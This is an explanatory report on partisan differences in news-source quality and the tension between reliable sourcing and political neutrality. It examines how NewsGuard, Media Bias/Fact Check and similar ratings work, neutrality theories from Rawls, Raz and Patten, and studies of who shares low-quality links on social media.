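# Political differences in information quality, and the conflict between reliable sourcing and political neutrality

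## What source quality, political leaning and neutrality mean

Reliable sourcing conflicts with political neutrality when the news outlets that carry one political side's views have been less accurate than those that carry the other side's. This can affect anyone who selects sources for other people, including encyclopedia editors, social media platforms and companies whose AI systems answer questions from web documents. Choosing the more accurate outlets tilts the selection toward one side, while choosing equally from both sides lets in more errors. Many studies, most of them about the United States in the past decade, have found that low-quality news is more common on the right. Researchers still dispute the size of this gap, its causes, and how much of it comes from the way they measure it.

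In this report, misinformation means false or misleading content, whatever the intention of the person who spreads it. The research field is young. *False memories to fake news* (Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues, 2026) counts 118 academic papers from 2011 with the word "misinformation" in their catalogue data, and 3,380 from 2023. Before 2016, the largest established group of such papers was instead about how misleading details can alter a witness's memory.

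Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the country should adopt a carbon tax. The system first searches the web and selects documents to write from, a step that engineers call retrieval. The search returns ten articles for the tax and ten against. The developer uses a source rating, which scores each outlet's overall reliability, and has set the system to drop any article from an outlet that scores below 60 out of 100. This leaves nine articles for the tax and four against, so if the chatbot writes from these, supporters of the tax supply more than two thirds of its material. To equalise the numbers, the developer must either restore five articles against the tax from outlets that failed the test or remove five articles for it from outlets that passed.

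The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025), which analyzed 29 million articles, found that reliable sites generally leaned left and unreliable ones were furthest to the right, although they covered similar topics. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that if information quality differs by viewpoint, a developer who pursues neutrality may have to include worse information, even misinformation. In instructions that appear in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Anthropic told its model Claude Opus 4.7 to end any case it makes for a position with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes, even when it agrees with the position, so the model needs sources for those too.

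### Claims, outlets, viewpoints and people

Each of these statements needs its own evidence, though it is easy to infer each one from the one before: a political side's outlets score badly, its claims are false, the side is wrong, and its supporters are gullible.

Most large studies of online news rate outlets instead of checking individual claims. A low-credibility source is an outlet that scores below a stated threshold on a named rating, so the label describes the outlet and not each of its articles. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the platform X, matched the web addresses in posts against a list of low-credibility sites and a list of mainstream outlets. This labeled about 2.2% of the records, 0.82% as low-credibility and 1.38% as high-credibility. The study rated outlets because nobody has yet established whether a post is true when a platform first decides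 whether to recommend it.

A source's rating does not establish whether a particular story is true. *Information disorders on Italian Facebook during COVID-19 infodemic* (2020) acknowledges this limit in its own labels, noting that unreliable sites also publish true news and that wrong reports in traditional outlets are not rare. *Different Spirals of Sameness* (2019) gives an example. The Guardian reported that Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, had met Julian Assange of WikiLeaks, which both men denied. Conspiracy-minded sites such as Natural News attacked the story as fake, and they seemed to have a point, since mainstream journalists were themselves still arguing over whether the report was sound. A general rating of either outlet would have been little help in judging that story. *Specious Sites* (2023) distinguishes between sites and stories, describing sites as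 "unreliable" and reserving "misinformation" and "disinformation" for stories that experts had already found to be false.

You can't tell from outlet scores alone which side shares more false articles, or by how much. Suppose sides A and B each share 100 links, and 30 of A's and 10 of B's go to low-credibility outlets, a ratio of three to one. If one in ten articles from those outlets is false, and one in a hundred from all others, A will have shared an average of 3.7 false articles and B 1.9, a ratio of about two to one. But if three in ten articles from B's low-credibility outlets are false, B's total rises to 3.9, more than A's.

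An outlet's reliability score does not measure the merit of the viewpoints it publishes. An opponent of the carbon tax can argue from official figures on what rural households spend on fuel, and that argument is no weaker because some website makes it badly. Similarly, a high score does not make the policies on an outlet's opinion page wise. The score also reflects the editorial framework of whoever rates the outlet, and it can hide differences between topics, since a newspaper may be careful about taxes but careless about vaccines. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) acknowledges this limit in the widely used ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check.

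*Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation* (2020) defines each user's misinformation score as the fraction of all the links they shared that led to low-quality sources. The score measures what people posted, not whether they believed it, and a party's average says little about any one member. People's opinions also don't divide neatly by party. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four issues each, drawn at random from a list of twenty. Many gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers, and positions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main left-right divide.

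Political leaning means the position of an outlet, user or text on a left-right scale, and researchers judge it from content or from the audience. Public opinion is a poor guide to it. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, cite a 2018 British survey in which 22% of respondents thought the BBC leaned left and 18% thought it leaned right. Among left-wing respondents 41% saw a right-wing bias and 9% a left-wing one; among right-wing respondents 50% saw a left-wing bias and 14% a right-wing one. So a source can look partisan to a great many people without that settling whether it is. (Complaints from both sides do not prove that it is neutral, either.)

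### Neutrality of procedure and neutrality of outcome

Neutrality of procedure means applying the same rule to every side, whatever the result. Neutrality of outcome means producing equal results for every side, such as equal citations or equal penalties. The chatbot with its cut-off at 60 is neutral in procedure but not in outcome, since the result is nine articles against four.

Political philosophers have debated a similar distinction for decades, though they were asking how a state should treat citizens with different ideas of a good life. John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. A state with neutral aims does nothing *intended* to favour one idea of a good life over another. He thought neutral effects were impossible, because schools and other institutions will always make some ways of life easier to sustain than others. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing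 Contradiction*, read him as showing that no state can satisfy all three at once.

*The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) describes Joseph Raz's account, in which a person is neutral only if they can affect the fortunes of the parties, help or hinder them equally, and act as they do because the effect is equal. Raz tested this definition on the war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no dealings with either country, but suppose it could have supplied a useful commodity that one of them lacked and the other had in plenty. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay had to start shipments to stay neutral, yet most people would say that shipments would have broken its neutrality. The verdict depends on the baseline, and Raz saw no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another. Someone who selects news sources has the same problem, because equal results could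 mean half the citations for each party, or citations in proportion to each party's share of voters or of reliable outlets.

Scholars disagree about how much neutrality this argument leaves possible. Fisher and colleagues find encouragement in Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", while Iwasa reads Raz as arguing that a state cannot even approximate neutrality.

Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, argues that the two usual definitions of neutrality are inadequate. Neutrality of intention is too easy to satisfy, because a government could establish the majority religion purely to strengthen its own authority, with no opinion on whether the religion is true, and still count as neutral. Neutrality of effect is too hard to satisfy, because nearly every law fails the test, including laws that protect basic liberties. He proposes *neutrality of treatment*, which depends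 on what the state provides. For example, a town opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many residents want softball and only a handful want cricket, so the cricketers never get a game together, but the town has treated them equally. Neutrality of procedure is close to this idea. Patten adds that neutrality is a weighty reason that other reasons can sometimes override, and this seems right for sources too.

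A rule can apply equally to everyone and still be chosen for a partisan reason. For example, a developer could pick a cut-off of 60 because it removes the other party's newspapers. Outsiders cannot see motives, so some philosophers apply the test of neutrality to the justifications that officials give in public, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. For a source filter, that would mean publishing the rule along with the reasons for it.

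If the two sides really do differ in how often they publish falsehoods, equal procedures and equal outcomes come apart as a matter of arithmetic. Computer scientists met this problem in work on fair prediction. Dai and Xiao give the formula, which is due to Alexandra Chouldechova:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

For a filter that flags false articles, *p* is the base rate, the share of a side's articles that are false. *PPV* is the share of flagged articles that are false, *FNR* is the share of false articles that the filter misses, and *FPR* is the share of true articles that it wrongly flags. Suppose each side publishes 1,000 articles, of which 100 are false on the first side and 300 on the second. On both sides, the filter catches 80% of the false articles, and 80% of its flags are correct. It wrongly flags 20 of the first side's 900 true articles, or 2.2%,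 and 60 of the second side's 700, or 8.6%. A true article from the second side is therefore almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged, even though the filter has the same *PPV* and *FNR* on both sides. The developer can equalise the *FPR* only by making the *PPV* or *FNR* unequal, unless the filter is perfect or the base rates match. The trade-off may be modest in practice. Dai and Xiao cite tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to fairness on several measures once the researchers tolerated small differences.

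The kind of neutrality to aim for depends on its purpose. Waldron (1998) argued in *Neutrality, Political* that the choice between asking the state to act for neutral reasons and asking it to have an equal impact has to come from the deeper values behind the demand for neutrality. Stray and colleagues want an information source that people on both sides trust, so they define neutrality by the approval its answers get. They consider only answers that nobody could make more popular with one side without losing approval on the other, and choose the one with the smallest approval gap between the sides. Someone who cares mainly about treating publishers fairly would define neutrality by the rule rather than by outcomes.

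### Equal weight, due weight and false balance

Equal weight means giving each side or source the same space or influence, regardless of reliability. For example, a television debate might give five minutes each to one guest who supports a carbon tax and one who opposes it.

Under Wikipedia's due weight rule, editors must give each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. If eighteen of twenty sound studies found that carbon taxes cut emissions and two found no effect, an article would spend most of its length on the eighteen and a few sentences on the two. The split could be very different if space depended on public support instead.

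False balance is presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. An example would be a reporter summing up those twenty studies as "experts are divided". Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism" and list it among the risks of chatbots that present every reasonable view.

Equal weight does not have to create false balance, because the host of the debate can tell viewers that one guest speaks for two studies out of twenty. Due weight is vulnerable to errors in an earlier decision about which sources are reliable. If raters unfairly mark down the outlets or journals that support a view, the view loses its support from sources rated reliable, and then its space in the article, but the article will still look proportionate.

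### Empirical questions and value questions

Some questions about a carbon tax are empirical, such as whether it cuts emissions, by how much, and which households pay for it. Sources can be more or less accurate about these. Whether a poorer household today should pay more so that people in 2100 face less warming is a question of values, and even an outlet that always gets the facts right has no special authority to answer it.

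A distinction from Rawls helps show why this matters for neutrality. The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon explains that a criminal trial aims to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, a result that is right independently of the procedure, and that no procedure always achieves it. In a lottery, no result is right beforehand, and any result of a fair draw is just. Empirical questions are like the trial in that a method that treats both sides identically can still give a false answer, and its even-handedness doesn't excuse the error. Value questions are not lotteries, but they have no independent answer that all parties accept, so more depends on whether each side got a fair hearing.

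Stray and colleagues asked about questions of value, such as "do you favor carbon taxes?", and left out questions of fact, such as "is climate change occurring?". On their twenty issues, an answer with one short paragraph for each side won average approval of 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal one, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that balance can satisfy both sides on questions of value, but it does not show what happens when one side has the facts wrong. The researchers expect that their standard would push answers toward accuracy in those cases too, but they offer this as a hypothesis.

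Most real questions, such as "Should we have a carbon tax?", involve both facts and values. A system that treats such a question as purely empirical will present a value judgement as a finding. It will give a false emissions figure the same weight as a true one if it treats the question as purely a matter of opinion. It should instead separate the parts of the question and use source reliability to decide only those that evidence can decide, though people will disagree about where to draw some of the lines.

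Most of the evidence is American, and American political labels often don't fit other countries. Menzner and Leidner note that universal healthcare is a left-wing cause in the United States, while mainstream conservative parties in many European countries support it, and that in some countries a left-right scale may not fit at all. Researchers therefore have to measure an outlet's leaning, and any gap in reliability between left and right, separately in each country.

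## How news sources are rated, and whether the ratings are fair

Most studies that compare the news quality of left and right rely on source ratings produced by others, because checking pages one at a time takes too long. For *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression* (2025), Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million search results and judged each page by its website's score. A flaw in a rating therefore carries over into every study that uses it.

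### How NewsGuard scores an outlet

The company NewsGuard employs journalists to rate news sites. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* (April 2026 version) lists nine criteria worth a total of 100 points. Each criterion is pass or fail, so a site gets all of that criterion's points or none. The table shows scores for the Harbour Post, an invented local news site that has three reporters and has been publishing for five years.

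| Criterion | Points | Harbour Post |
|---|---|---|
| No significant level of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 | 22: its errors are minor |
| Responsible gathering and presentation of information | 18 | 18: it cites documents and witnesses |
| Effective correction of errors | 12.5 | 0: it has published no correction for over a year |
| Responsible handling of news and opinion | 12.5 | 0: unlabelled columns run among the news |
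| No deceptive headlines | 10 | 10 |
| Disclosure of ownership and financing | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Clear labels on advertising | 7.5 | 7.5: it carries no advertising, so it gets the points |
| Disclosure of who is in charge | 5 | 5 |
| Names of authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 | 0: it gives first names only |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** |

A NewsGuard analyst reviews the site, drafts an explanation of each judgement, and contacts the publisher if the site seems likely to fail any criterion. Editors and both chief executives then check the draft. The Post's score of 70 puts it in the 60 to 74 band, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions". NewsGuard calls sites below 60 unreliable.

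Sites earn points for openness and newsroom habits as well as accuracy. If the Post also hid its owner, ran unlabelled advertisements and named no editor, it would drop to 50 and count as unreliable without having published any serious falsehoods. In theory, a site could fail the first two criteria, pass the other seven and score 60, though in practice a site that leaves serious falsehoods uncorrected should lose the points for corrections too. So a low score is evidence of carelessness about facts, but it can also have other causes.

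### Other ratings, and how far they agree

Media Bias/Fact Check, a website founded by Dave Van Zandt, rates factual reporting and political bias separately. On its ten-point factual scale, higher scores are worse, and a score of 7 or more means "low" or "very low", according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. Ad Fontes Media, a public benefit corporation, rates each outlet by assessing a sample of its content, according to Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*. At least three analysts score each article for reliability and bias, with a balance of people who describe themselves as left, right and centre.

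Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared these three ratings with three others: trust scores that eight professional fact-checkers gave to 60 sites, a compilation of several lists of problematic sites, and the Iffy index of unreliable sites. They measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relation. The pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Here are some of the scores, which the researchers rescaled so that 0 is the worst and 1 the best:

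| Outlet | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Common Dreams (left) | not public | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Raw Story (left) | not public | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Fox News (right) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart (right) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

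The raters agree more on how outlets rank than on how bad they are. Media Bias/Fact Check rates Common Dreams well, but the fact-checkers gave it nearly the lowest possible rating. A cut-off of 0.60 fails 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those Ad Fontes rated, partly because the two lists contain different sites.

Lin and colleagues also built a combined rating of 11,520 sites. No rater had covered them all, so the researchers first used a statistical model to estimate the missing scores from the existing ones. They then used principal component analysis to extract the single dimension that best accounted for the differences among sites. This dimension captured 68% of the variation. Natural News scored 0 and Reuters scored 1.

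Two features of this rating matter when comparing left and right. The six sources of ratings are not all independent, because the Iffy index draws its sites from those that Media Bias/Fact Check had already marked down. The researchers also included ratings of how unbiased each outlet is, as well as how accurate, so a strongly partisan outlet on either side can lose quality points for its partisanship as well as its errors.

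### How researchers measure an outlet's leaning

One way to rate an outlet's political leaning is to judge its content. Media Bias/Fact Check uses seven labels from far left to far right, and NewsGuard classifies outlets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. The other way is to look at who shares the outlet's stories.

Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, took the second approach. They matched over 1.5 million Twitter accounts to US voter records, using names and locations and accepting a match only if it was unique. They then counted who had shared links to each of 129,000 websites between 2011 and 2022. A data firm supplied each person's likely party, which agreed with official registration 94% of the time where both were available. An outlet's score is

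$$P = \frac{r - d}{r + d}$$

where *r* is the fraction of the panel's link-sharing Republicans who shared the site at least once, and *d* is the same fraction for Democrats. If 4% of the Republicans and 6% of the Democrats shared it, the score is (0.04 − 0.06) / (0.04 + 0.06) = −0.2. A score of −1 means that only Democrats shared the site, and +1 that only Republicans did. CNN scores −0.132, so Democrats were about 30% more likely than Republicans to share it.

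A score of zero does not mean that an outlet is neutral. Democrats in the panel shared an average of 74.9 different sites each, and Republicans 54.5. A site whose reach in each party was proportional to those averages would score about −0.16, which is further toward the Democrats than CNN's score. People who quote an article to attack it also count as part of the outlet's audience.

The DomainDemo scores correlate above 0.9 with other audience-based scores, but only about 0.74 to 0.77 with the labels of Media Bias/Fact Check and AllSides, another company that rates bias. So the choice of method moves some outlets from one group to another. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) counts outlets between −0.33 and 0.33 as centrist, which puts CNN in the centre, while Rönnback and colleagues note that earlier studies assumed CNN's content leaned left. When a large mainstream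 outlet changes groups, the average quality of "the left" can change even if no outlet's reporting has changed.

### Where the low scores fall

In NewsGuard's data, low scores are concentrated on the right. *Friends as Sensors* (Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues, 2026) grouped tweets from around the 2024 US election that linked to rated outlets by NewsGuard's own labels of the outlets' political leaning. Among randomly chosen users, the middle half of tweets linking to left-leaning outlets had scores from 80 to 100, compared with 30 to 69.5 for right-leaning outlets. The split was similar among the better-connected accounts that these users retweeted.

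Ad Fontes's ratings are more symmetrical between left and right. *Susceptibility of Communities against Low-Credibility Content in Social News Websites* (Bayiz, Amini and colleagues, 2024) used its scores for 223 sources and found that extreme left and extreme right sources had similarly low credibility. The paper also scored 3,155 users of four political forums on Reddit by the posts they had supported or opposed. Here, right-leaning users had clearly lower credibility, with a correlation of −0.76. The researchers suspect this is because people on these forums shared extreme right sources more often than extreme left ones.

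If they are right, the two findings are compatible, because one is based on outlets and the other on shares. If each side had one careful outlet with a score of 90 and one careless outlet with a score of 30, the average outlet would score 60 on both sides. But if three quarters of the right's links went to its careless outlet, and only a quarter of the left's did, the average link would score 45 on the right and 75 on the left. Angermaier and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the supply of news rather than from the people who share it. Their tweet counts alone can't establish that, since a few popular outlets could produce the same result.

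It also matters which outlets are rated. NewsGuard had rated 8,178 sites by late 2022, but at that time Lin and colleagues could get only 283 free ratings from Ad Fontes, most of them high. If one side has many more small, bad websites than the other, a short list of well-known outlets will miss most of them. Even long lists have gaps. In Yang's study, more than a quarter of the news sites that AI systems cited had no quality score in the combined rating.

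A researcher can also make the same scores look like a problem of one side or of both by changing the cut-off. For example, these ten politically aligned outlets score below 0.60 in the combined rating: Infowars (0.05), Gateway Pundit (0.11), Newsmax (0.29), Breitbart (0.30), Daily Caller (0.47) and Fox News (0.53) on the right, and Daily Kos (0.41), Raw Story (0.46), Common Dreams (0.54) and MSNBC (0.59) on the left. Four outlets on the right and none on the left fall below a cut-off of 0.35. At 0.50, which Yang used, the counts are five and two, and at 0.60 they are six and four. These ten are only examples that Lin and colleagues happened to print, so the ratios don't describe the whole market. A study that reports results at several cut-offs, or the full range of scores, deserves more trust.

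### Whether the raters share a political outlook

Conservative critics argue that the ratings reflect the raters' politics. An article on The Patriot Post (2023), a conservative site, relayed the complaint that NewsGuard's scores are entirely subjective. Its example was the New York Times, which had a perfect score despite what the article called false and partisan reporting on Donald Trump and Russia.

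NewsGuard's *Global Leader in Information Reliability* calls its criteria apolitical and its process transparent. The company also argues that there is no liberal or conservative way to publish a correction. That argument works well for corrections, which anyone can count, but it is weaker for the 22-point criterion, where an analyst has to decide whether a site's falsehoods are serious and frequent enough to fail the site. A perfect score also means less than it seems to, because a site can make major mistakes and still earn one if it generally corrects them quickly and openly.

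Ad Fontes provides a partial test, since its panels include analysts from the right. They put the New York Times above Fox News, and Fox News above Breitbart, the same order as NewsGuard. It is hard to explain that order by the politics of one company's staff. The distance between the Times and Fox is smaller, though, at 0.20 against 0.43, and the panels score Common Dreams and Raw Story about as low as the two right-wing outlets. (The scales differ, so the distances are only roughly comparable.)

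Balanced panels only partly answer the objection. People who take a job rating news may respect conventional journalism more than other members of their party do. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging ratings from many people removes individual biases but not shared ones. In a more demanding test, researchers have also asked ordinary Republicans and Democrats to rate outlets.

### Whether the criteria favour established outlets

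The Harbour Post lost 12.5 points because it had not published a correction for over a year. NewsGuard requires evidence of at least one correction a year from any site more than a year old, though it does not require a written corrections policy. A careful site with three reporters might not make enough mistakes to meet this requirement, which a large newspaper meets easily. NewsGuard admits to a similar problem with authors' names. Outlets in dangerous places sometimes withhold them to protect their staff, which lowers an otherwise perfect score to 95.

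An accurate outlet can lose 50 points by failing only the criteria on corrections, opinion and transparency. This would distort a comparison of left and right if one side's outlets were younger or smaller on average.

NewsGuard's defenders can point out that most of these criteria are easy to meet. A site can name its owner and label its opinion columns in an afternoon, and the company says more than 2,000 websites have improved their practices after contact with its analysts. Some evidence also suggests that small outlets do well. NewsGuard's *Pennsylvania News Integrity Report* covered local newspapers, television, radio and digital-only sites, and found 70% of the outlets highly credible, with an average score of 93.4. That makes a heavy penalty for being local unlikely, but it doesn't show whether new outlets score lower than equally accurate old ones. Researchers could examine that by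 repeating their comparisons with only the 22-point criterion, because missing bylines couldn't explain any gap that remained.

### Misleading stories in reputable outlets

Outlet scores also miss misleading stories in good newspapers. A 2024 study in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand suggests that such stories can matter more than fake news. It examined which Facebook content had put Americans off the COVID-19 vaccine.

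MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how researchers showed people headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some mainstream and some known misinformation, and measured how each one changed their intention to get vaccinated. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) reports that 18,725 people took part in the experiments. How strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine harms people's health reliably predicted its effect. The team then used crowd ratings and a language-processing model to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links that circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and multiplied each effect by the link's number of views.

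The links had 2.7 billion views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation accounted for 0.3% of those views, and links to low-credibility outlets for 5.1%. A flagged link did more damage per view, but few people saw one. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the findings, flagged content lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged content that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

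The most viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably never opened it. The Tribune has a NewsGuard score of 92, so a filter based on outlets would have let the story through.

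The figure of 46 compares flagged links with unflagged ones, and some unflagged links came from low-credibility outlets. It is also an estimate of people's intentions, extrapolated from experiments, not a count of vaccinations. The basic point still holds despite both caveats, because low-credibility outlets had such a small share of the views. The study does not establish which political side gains or loses when outlet scores miss such stories.

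In *Highbrow climate misinformation*, the philosopher Joseph Heath discusses the widespread belief that climate change will, within a few decades, leave people poorer than they are today. He accepts that this could happen, but says that none of the studies predict it. Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, extends this idea in Persuasion's *How to Confront Highbrow Misinformation*. He argues that respectable institutions seldom publish outright falsehoods, but mislead by what they select, omit and emphasise. For example, it may be accurate that women earn 85 cents for every dollar that men earn, but the figure ignores differences in occupation and working hours. A reporter who uses it to call for equal pay for equal work wrongly implies that it compares people doing the same work. Williams's examples all favour progressive causes, which he attributes to the politics of graduates.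 Colleagues normally catch one another's biases, but they can't if nearly all of them share the same one.

NewsGuard's criteria cover part of this, since a site can fail for leaving out extensive evidence against its claims. But the omissions have to be egregious and occur at a significant level, so an ordinary article about the pay gap would not lower a newspaper's score. If high-scoring outlets lean left and their misleading stories do too, outlet scores understate the left's share of misleading content. Outlet scores also overstate the amount of bad content on low-scoring sites, because, as Lin and colleagues point out, these sites often reprint accurate reports from agencies such as the Associated Press. Where most of the low-scoring sites are on the right, both errors make the gap between left and right look larger than it is.

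Neither Heath nor Williams counts articles, so we cannot tell from their argument how much smaller the true gap might be. Williams does not think it would disappear. He considers alternative media far worse than the institutions he criticises, and notes that people inside those institutions exposed nearly all his examples. When Elon Musk took up one of these examples, official failures over child abuse gangs in Britain, almost all the real evidence he cited came from government reports and professional journalists.

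## What people and politicians share on social media

To measure how much low-quality news people share, researchers apply outl's quality ratings to the links that users and politicians post. In American data, the right nearly always shares more low-quality links than the left, but the size of the gap depends heavily on whom the researchers count and how.

### A few accounts with most of the links

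*Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to US voter records and collected their tweets from August to early December 2016. It defined fake news sources as outlets that look like news organisations but lack the editorial processes that keep news accurate. Among people who shared any political content, fewer than 5% of those on the left or in the centre shared anything from such a source, compared with 11% on the right and 21% on the extreme right.

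About 16 accounts, or 0.1% of the panel, made 79.8% of the shares from fake news sources. The median account in this group tweeted 71 times a day, while the median panel member tweeted once in ten days. The researchers thought many of the heavy sharers were probably people who used software to post for them. When so few accounts do most of the sharing, the percentage of links from fake news sources can be a poor guide to how many people share them. These sources received 6.7% of the panel's political links, but about 94% of the people who posted political links never posted one from them.

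Grinberg and colleagues also estimated what people saw by sampling tweets from the accounts each person followed. On the left, 2.5% of people got at least 5% of the political links they saw from fake news sources, compared with 16.3% on the right. But liberals and conservatives who had seen a source that matched their own politics shared it at about the same rate. Much of the gap in sharing therefore seems to come from differences in what people see, although people choose whom to follow.

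Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues found a similar imbalance on Facebook around the 2020 election, in a study that *Science* published in 2023. Most of the stories that Facebook's partner fact-checkers had rated false circulated in a part of the news system with an almost wholly conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), based on Facebook's data on shared links, likewise found that conservative users mostly consumed news from lower-quality sites, especially if their views were extreme. Engagement with low-quality sites fell abruptly twice, each time when a different group of these sites suddenly disappeared, so the amount of low-quality news on a platform can evidently change fast without any change in its users' tastes.

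The way researchers select users can make results for the left and right look symmetrical. *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation* covered more than 15,000 Twitter accounts in June 2017. The correlation between a user's partisanship and their share of low-quality links was 0.64 on the left and 0.69 on the right. The researchers had first removed every active user who had shared no low-quality links, which excluded 30% of the left-leaning users but only 5% of the right-leaning ones. The correlations are good evidence that strong partisans on either side share worse sources than moderates do, but no evidence that the two sides share equal amounts of low-quality links.

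### Seven platforms in January 2024

Most of this research used Twitter or Facebook, and users have since spread across many more platforms. For *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected 10,966,502 posts from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn, most of them from January 2024. Every post linked to a news site covered by Lin and colleagues' combined rating. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o score each site's political leaning from −5 to 5 and checked the scores against older measures.

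Average news quality was lower on platforms where the news leaned further right, with a correlation of −0.929. Within each platform, conservative users also shared lower-quality news than liberal users did. Mosleh and colleagues point out that crowds with equal numbers from each party rate outlets much as professionals do, which makes it less likely that biased raters produced this pattern.

Averaging removes the differences between individuals, so a correlation of −0.929 across seven platform averages does not show that politics almost determines what a person shares. In *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation*, Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022) scored individual users in a set of more than 260 million tweets about Covid-19 from January to July 2020. Users who shared more conservative sites also shared less factual ones, but the correlation was only −0.198, so political leaning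 accounted for about 4% of the variation. The two studies cover different topics and years, and averaging may not explain the whole difference. Still, political leaning predicts a platform's average news quality much better than it predicts the quality of the news an individual shares.

Rao and colleagues then compared the sites each user shared with the sites shared by the accounts that user retweeted. Conservatives saw and shared more misinformation overall. But hardliners on both sides shared a less factual mix of sites than the accounts they retweeted, and liberal hardliners were more active in doing so. Moderates, who made up most of the sample, tended to share a more factual mix than the accounts they retweeted.

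High-quality news was far more common than low-quality news across the seven platforms combined, and users of the right-leaning platforms shared more high-quality right-leaning sources than users elsewhere did. Scores at the low end of the scale are harder to interpret. The most-shared site in the worst-rated group was BitChute, and in the next group it was Rumble. Anyone can upload videos to either site, so one score covers thousands of unrelated people and is an even rougher guide to a single item than a newspaper's score.

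The study also measured likes and reshares. Among posts by the same user, those linking to the lowest-quality sites got roughly 7% more engagement than those linking to the highest-quality sites. This pattern held on all seven platforms, including the left-leaning ones and Mastodon, which orders posts chronologically rather than by popularity. Right-leaning news had no such general advantage. It did better on right-leaning platforms and worse on left-leaning ones. Left-wing audiences therefore also reward weaker sources a little, or at least fail to reward the best ones. The pattern came more from low engagement with a few well-known outlets, such as the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, than from unusually high engagement with low-quality sites.

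### Random users and well-connected accounts

One hypothesis is that the worst news comes from influential accounts, and that ordinary users of both parties behave much alike. Angermaier and colleagues tested the first part using the friendship paradox, which is that a person's friends have more friends, on average, than the person does, because popular people appear on many friend lists. The researchers drew 9,741 random accounts, with about 27 million tweets, and then 9,121 of the accounts those users had retweeted, with about 31 million tweets. The second group's posts had about 175 times as many views per account.

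The news shared by the well-connected accounts was no worse than the news shared by the random users, with median NewsGuard scores of 91.25 and 90 respectively. Quality varied with the outlet's political leaning, and the gap between left and right was similar in both groups. A platform that restricted its largest accounts would reduce the reach of both the low-quality and the good news they share.

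The comparison uses only the tweets that linked to an outlet NewsGuard had rated. These were 0.81% of the random users' tweets (about 220,000) and 3.49% of the others' (about 1.1 million). The random sample also goes back to 2015, while the other covers only June to October 2024, so a change in news quality over those years could hide a difference between the two groups.

In both groups, original tweets with links to higher-scoring outlets got more views. This is compatible with the 7% advantage for low-quality links, because Mosleh and colleagues compared posts by the same user, while Angermaier and colleagues compared posts by different users. Suppose an account with a million followers usually links to Reuters, and one with a hundred followers usually links to Infowars. Reuters links will get far more views in total, even if each account does slightly better when it links to Infowars.

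What people see can also change while what they share stays the same. Between June and October 2024, average views rose about 2.5-fold for well-connected accounts' tweets about stories from right-leaning outlets, but stayed flat for their tweets about stories from left-leaning outlets. The random users' tweets showed no such rise. The researchers could not tell whether X had changed its ranking or whether audiences had turned to large right-wing accounts during the campaign.

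### Members of Congress

Politicians are easier to study than the public because researchers know who they are and which party they belong to. Greene's *Partisan Differences in the Sharing of Low-Quality News Sources* covers more than 300,000 links that members of Congress posted on Facebook from 2016 to 2021. Of the Republicans' links, 4.18% went to low-quality outlets, compared with 0.09% of the Democrats', a ratio of about 46 to 1.

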